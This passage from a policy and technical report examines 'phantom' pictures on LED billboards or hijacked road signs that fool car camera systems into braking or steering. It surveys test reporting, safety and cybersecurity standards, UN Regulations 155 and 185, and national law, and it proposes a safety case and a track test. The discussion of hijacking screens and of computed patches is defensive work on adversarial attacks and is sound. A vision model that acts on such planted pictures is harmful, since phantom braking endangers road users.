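Here *s* stands for the attacker's choices and *e* for everything else. *F* is the probability that the car responds unsafely, and E is the average over *e*. An attacker who can wait for dusk also controls part of *e*. Random runs cannot give an upper limit on *R*, however many there are, because the maximum may lie at a setting nobody tried or a picture nobody has made yet. The worst result found by a search is a lower limit on *R*. A low result is more reassuring if the testers searched hard, so they should report their access to the model, the number of attempts and the time they spent.

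### What a study has to report

An unreported detail can make a large difference, as an example from outside road safety shows. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lens, a method that picks the camera settings that make an image classifier most confident. In tests on photographs of printed images, Lens did much better than the camera's automatic exposure. The researchers used prints partly because a screen emits its own light and so responds less to room lighting.

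Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tried to repeat the result with 20 of the images. The published description did not fully explain how the images had been scaled for printing, so they built four versions of the set-up. These are the average accuracies of 12 classifiers:

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens |
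|---|---|---|
| Original recordings of the same 20 images | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, camera zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, camera zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

The advantage of Lens disappeared in all four versions and in a pilot test with four real objects. Yuan and colleagues cannot say why, since their camera, lighting and printing all differed from the original and they used only 20 images. But the set-up clearly affected accuracy. Zooming in on the small print gave the camera nearly three times as many pixels across the image but raised accuracy by only seven percentage points. Enlarging the print from about 2 to 13 centimetres raised it by 32 points, probably because the small print had already lost the detail. A billboard study should therefore state how many LEDs the picture covers as well as how many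 camera pixels.

For another team to repeat a screen experiment, the report needs to include:

- the screen's type, size, LED spacing, reflectance, pulse rate, and peak and black luminance;
- the daylight on the screen's face and the direction of the sun;
- the camera's model, software version, focal length, and exposure time in each frame;
- the distances, angles and speeds, and the picture's width in camera pixels;
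- the type of content, and how long it was really on display, measured with a fast camera;
- the definition of success, the results in order, and what the vehicle did;
- the number of runs and sessions, any discarded runs, and the results of the controls.

Testing the camera by itself would also help. Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists dynamic range, flicker, flare and contrast among the properties the standard covers. Researchers can publish all of this without releasing the attack pattern.

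The main experiments with real screens report only some of these items:

| Experiment | Screen | Control | How success was reported | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues, Tesla | 42-inch television | No drive past the unaltered advertisement | No rate; conflicting durations | Stopped |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla | Television, size not given | Other patterns on the television | No rate | Wipers started |
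| Hoory and colleagues, parked car | 28- and 32-inch screens | No rate with the screens off | Share of frames | Not tested |
| Chahe and colleagues, robot car | Seven-inch LCD | No picture; printed picture | Share of frames; number of drives not given | Main results count frames, not stops |
| Sun and colleagues, robot car | Phone | No picture | Average steering angle | Steered left or right |

The two experiments on production cars give no success rate, so they cannot support even the simple 3 / *n* bound.

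## Who is responsible for the hazard under current rules and standards?

In 2021, a Tesla stopped for a stop sign pictured on a school-bus safety poster. Engineers would call this a performance limitation, because every part worked as designed but the design could not handle the scene. If an intruder had put the same picture on a digital billboard, engineers would call the braking the result of an attack. The camera would record a stop sign in both cases, and nobody would have broken into the car's computers. Which engineering standard applies therefore depends on someone's intention, which the car can't detect.

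### One error, two disciplines

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A detector that mistakes an advertisement for a road sign is a typical case. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers instead. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list the ways someone could attack a vehicle, rate how feasible and harmful each one is, and decide what to do about it.

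Safety and cybersecurity teams can reach very different estimates of the same risk. Suppose a car meets an advertisement containing a stop sign once every 100,000 kilometres and brakes for one in ten of these advertisements. That is one unneeded stop per million kilometres, which a safety team might accept. But if an attacker shows such a picture on a billboard that 20,000 of these cars pass each day, the same weakness causes 2,000 unneeded stops a day.

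Safety and security engineers may also both omit the hazard from their analyses. Safety engineers may leave planted pictures to the security engineers. Security engineers may start from the ways data enters a car, such as radio links, diagnostic ports and software updates, without counting the camera as one of them.

The cause of the error matters less under two other standards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including hazards from inadequate model outputs, so it applies naturally to a detector that reports a false sign. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions, but it does not set a minimum level of performance.

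All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they influence how carmakers meet binding rules. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of UN Regulation 155 map closely to those of ISO 21434.

### Does UN Regulation 155 cover a planted picture?

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation covers cars with at least one electronic control unit, which every modern car has, so it applies to driver assistance systems as well as automated driving systems. Regulation 2019/2144 makes it mandatory in the EU, according to IGARR's *Adoption of cybersecurity rules for L-category vehicles* (2025).

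The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera is an electronic component, but the regulation doesn't define "cyber threat". An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider and pairs most of them with mitigations. None of the entries mentions cameras, pictures or roadside displays. These come closest:

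| Listed threat | Listed mitigation | Fit with a planted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of messages or data the vehicle receives, such as radio or satellite navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | A picture carries no signature to verify |
| Accepting information from an untrusted source | The same | A camera has to look at untrusted surroundings |
| Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access | The threat may fit, but the mitigation does not |
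| Manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The threat fits, but the attacker needs no access |

The third entry is ambiguous because "wireless" may apply to the sensors too. The fourth is the closest match, since a magnet makes a gearbox sensor misread without any break-in, much as a picture does to a camera. But that entry is listed under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and the matching mitigation mentions only hardware tampering.

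The annex lists a more useful countermeasure under a different threat, the evasion of monitoring systems such as those that record a vehicle's journeys. It suggests comparing data from several sources to counter manipulated sensor data. For a false stop sign, that could mean checking the camera data against a map.

The regulation's general duties are much broader than its list of threats. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the listed threats and "any other relevant risk". If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another. The approval authority must refuse approval if the assessment is not exhaustive or the protection is inadequate. Researchers have published attacks that use screens and projectors against production cars, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that the risk was unknown.

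The authority tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on risks that the assessment rates as high. If the manufacturer rates planted pictures as a low risk, the authority may never test the car's response to a screen. The staff who judge the assessment should at least recognise both the security and the safety sides of the problem, because the regulation cites ISO 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 as examples of the knowledge they need.

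After approval, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles for attacks, report the results at least once a year, and provide data that allows investigators to analyse an attack. But after a phantom stop, the software and network logs could look normal. Investigators would need the camera frames from just before the braking, and the regulation does not specifically require a car to save them.

### The new rules for automated driving

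On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in two forms. One is UN Regulation 185, under which a national authority can approve a vehicle type and other participating countries recognise the approval. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country must turn into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to UN News (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect after that, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country may adopt all or part of the other version, or give written notice that it cannot, according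 to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, whether a mistake comes from a limitation of the system or an attack on it. A competent driver does not stop on a clear road for a stop sign in a hamburger advertisement, whoever put it there, so a car that stops falls short of the standard in that case. But the requirement applies to the system as a whole and may not rule out every individual mistake. A carmaker could argue that its cars meet it because they prevent far more collisions than phantom images cause.

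The rules also leave much of the proof to the manufacturer. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces his remarks in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, likewise describes a framework without a single performance threshold.

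Reporting requirements are less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to widen one category of reportable incident from the compromise of a control unit to "any cybersecurity threat identified" to that unit. The original wording would probably not have covered a phantom, because the control unit works normally but receives a misleading image. The new wording could cover it if the manufacturer regards the image as a threat to the control unit.

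Regulation 185 doesn't cover driver assistance systems, which include the Tesla functions involved in the television and billboard incidents. Regulation 155 still applies to those cars, but the human driver remains responsible for overriding the system's mistakes.

### National and EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls for measures to protect high-risk AI systems against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. However, most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to AI used as a safety component in type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

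The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. It makes an authorised company, not the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule equivalent to Regulation 155 applies to them. NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. Phantom braking could qualify as such a defect, whatever its cause. NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and false positives induced in machine learning systems.

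NHTSA also collects incident reports on automated driving and on assistance systems that both steer and control speed. In 2026, it asked to renew this programme for three years with lighter reporting requirements. The reports concern crashes, so a car that stopped for a phantom and drove on without crashing would not appear in them.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Mandatory? | Relevance to a planted picture |
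|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | No | Covers innocent pictures; excludes cyber threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021 | No | Covers attacks that the carmaker identifies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | No | Covers inadequate AI outputs |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No | Requires a safety case |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force; amended January 2025 | Yes, in the EU | General duty; no entry on pictures |
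| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Not yet | Competent human driver as benchmark |
| Global technical regulation | Adopted June 2026 | Only through national law | Same benchmark |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024 | Mostly indirect for vehicles | Names adversarial examples |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed 2024; not fully in effect | Once in effect | Careful and competent driver as benchmark |
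| NHTSA cybersecurity guidance | Published 2022 | No | Names altered signs and induced false positives |

### Rules for billboards and electronic signs

Rules for digital billboards, such as the luminance limits in Victoria and England, mostly protect human drivers from glare and distraction. They do little to prevent phantoms and may even help the camera record them slightly better. In the earlier night-time example, dimming the billboard from 300 to 150 cd/m², Victoria's limit for dark districts, would raise the clipping threshold from about 2% to 4% of the billboard's peak luminance, so the camera would capture slightly more of the picture.

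Limits on how often a billboard's picture changes are more useful. US federal guidance from 2007 recommends that billboards beside federally controlled routes show each message for eight seconds, and describes four to ten seconds as the usual range. States set the binding limits. If an advertisement must also be a still picture, a half-second flash breaks the rule, but a phantom that stays up for the full eight seconds complies. The limit would hinder a paying advertiser, but an intruder can ignore it unless the billboard's controller enforces it.

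Some traffic laws also restrict what a screen may show. In California, no one may display an unofficial sign in view of a highway if it imitates or resembles an official one. A realistic stop sign on a billboard could break that law, but an inspector might not object to a small one in a safety poster, because it wouldn't confuse a human driver. A computed patch that looks like blotches of colour doesn't resemble any official sign.

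The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of connected equipment to provide secure default settings and handle known vulnerabilities. IGARR explains that vehicle products already covered by Regulation 155 are exempt. Billboard media players are not exempt, so the Act should make weak default passwords rarer in new ones. But it generally does not apply to equipment sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies it, and billboards can stay in use for many years.

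Official electronic signs in the US must follow the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which the U.S. Department of Transportation recognises as the national standard for public roads. Its 11th edition took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Highway Administration, 2023), and a revision in March 2026 made technical corrections. The edition includes a part on automated vehicles, and Roundabout Tech hosts an unofficial copy of it, *Part 5 Automated Vehicles*.

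The draft of that edition included a recommendation on LED flicker. ATSSA, a trade association for road safety equipment, reports that experts consider flicker rates above 200 Hz a good starting point for making signs readable to vehicle cameras. At those rates, a camera could capture a full LED cycle in less than half the exposure time needed at the European standard's 90 Hz. The sign would therefore blur less as the car moves, though very short exposures could still miss the light.

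Such a recommendation, whatever its final wording, would help cameras read genuine signs but not reject false ones. It also would not apply to advertising. AASHTO Journal's *New Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices Issued* notes that the manual covers only traffic control devices, meaning signs, signals and road markings. The manual would therefore not limit the flicker rate of a billboard next to a compliant speed limit sign.

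### A safety case for screens

A safety case could start from the claim that, in its stated operating conditions, the car does not brake, steer or speed up dangerously because of a picture on a screen. The table divides that claim into parts.

| Claim | Responsible | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera records lit screens in a known way | Camera supplier | IEEE 2020-2024 flicker measurements | They do not show whether a picture stays recognisable |
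| The car does not act on signs or people pictured in advertisements | Carmaker | GhostBusters caught 99.4% of signs projected at night | No published test of this defence on an LED billboard |
| The car still obeys genuine electronic signs | Carmaker | Track runs past genuine signs | A hijacked official sign looks genuine |
| A mistaken reaction stays mild | Carmaker | Calculations for gentle braking | Gentle braking needs early detection |
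| A billboard shows only approved pictures | Screen operator | Signed files and access logs | Attackers can use their own monitors |
| An official sign shows only authorised messages | Road authority | Security audits | Auditors found serious gaps at Germany's motorway company |
| The carmaker finds and corrects errors in service | Carmaker | Monitoring under Regulation 155 | The car may not have saved the camera frames |

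The carmaker has to make the whole case for the vehicle's approval because it is the applicant. It must also manage risks from its suppliers under Regulation 155, so it could contractually require a camera supplier to provide exposure data and flicker measurements. But it normally has no contract with the owner of a billboard or the authority that runs a motorway sign.

The argument should therefore rest on the claims about the car itself, which have to hold even when an attacker controls the screen. The claims about screen operators and road authorities should count as extra protection. Even if better security prevented nine out of ten billboard hijackings, the tenth billboard could still show a phantom to every passing car.

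Responsibility is hardest to assign when an intruder hijacks an official sign. A car that ignored a genuine speed limit could be breaking the law, and it cannot distinguish a genuine limit from one the intruder set. The road authority has to prevent the intrusion, but the carmaker can limit the damage by programming the car not to accelerate when a sign shows a limit far above the one on the map, and not to brake hard when the sign shows one far below.

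### Is a specific test needed?

One argument for leaving the rules as they are is that the existing duties are broad. Carmakers must assess risks exhaustively, which would be hard to claim if they ignored planted pictures. Their automated cars must also drive like a competent human, and a car that regularly stopped for advertisements would fail that requirement. A regulator can apply both duties to new kinds of attack as they appear. A fixed test covers only the pictures in it, and a carmaker could train its detector to ignore those pictures without fixing the underlying weakness.

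Specific wording can also restrict designs unintentionally. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), an expert from the engineering association SAE International accepted in 2023 that cryptographic authentication could be a good defence against spoofed messages, but warned that one reading of the threat list in Regulation 155's annex might restrict other designs. A rule requiring cars to ignore every sign on an advertising screen could likewise restrict designs, and might make cars miss a temporary roadworks sign on a similar panel.

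Supporters of a specific test can argue that the general duties have produced little public information. Regulation 155 does not require manufacturers to publish their risk assessments, so outsiders cannot compare two cars or tell whether a carmaker considered screens. Two carmakers can meet the same duty with very different amounts of testing. The published experiments do not supply the missing information, because the two that used screens on production cars were reported without success rates.

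A short track test would address much of this. The car would drive past a real LED panel showing an advertisement with an added stop sign or pedestrian, then make the control runs that any screen experiment needs. The tester could choose the pictures on the day from a large, changing collection, so that carmakers could not prepare for specific ones. A car that failed would have a weakness that anyone could exploit without knowing its software, though passing would not show that it could resist a determined attacker.

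Such a test makes more sense for legible pictures than for computed patches. Any tester can show a picture of a stop sign to any car and knows how a competent driver would respond. A patch computed for one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety, so passing the test would be little evidence that a car is safe. The carmaker is better placed to test patches because it has access to its own model and can search for the worst case.

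The test wouldn't need a new regulation. The UN's experts are preparing guidance on how to apply the automated driving rules, including what evidence manufacturers should provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that the experts planned to refine for a meeting in September 2026. The guidance could include an example involving screens, which would be easier to change than the regulation itself. The guidance would not cover driver assistance systems, but an approval authority could already run the same test on them under Regulation 155, which allows it to look beyond the risks that the manufacturer rated as high.
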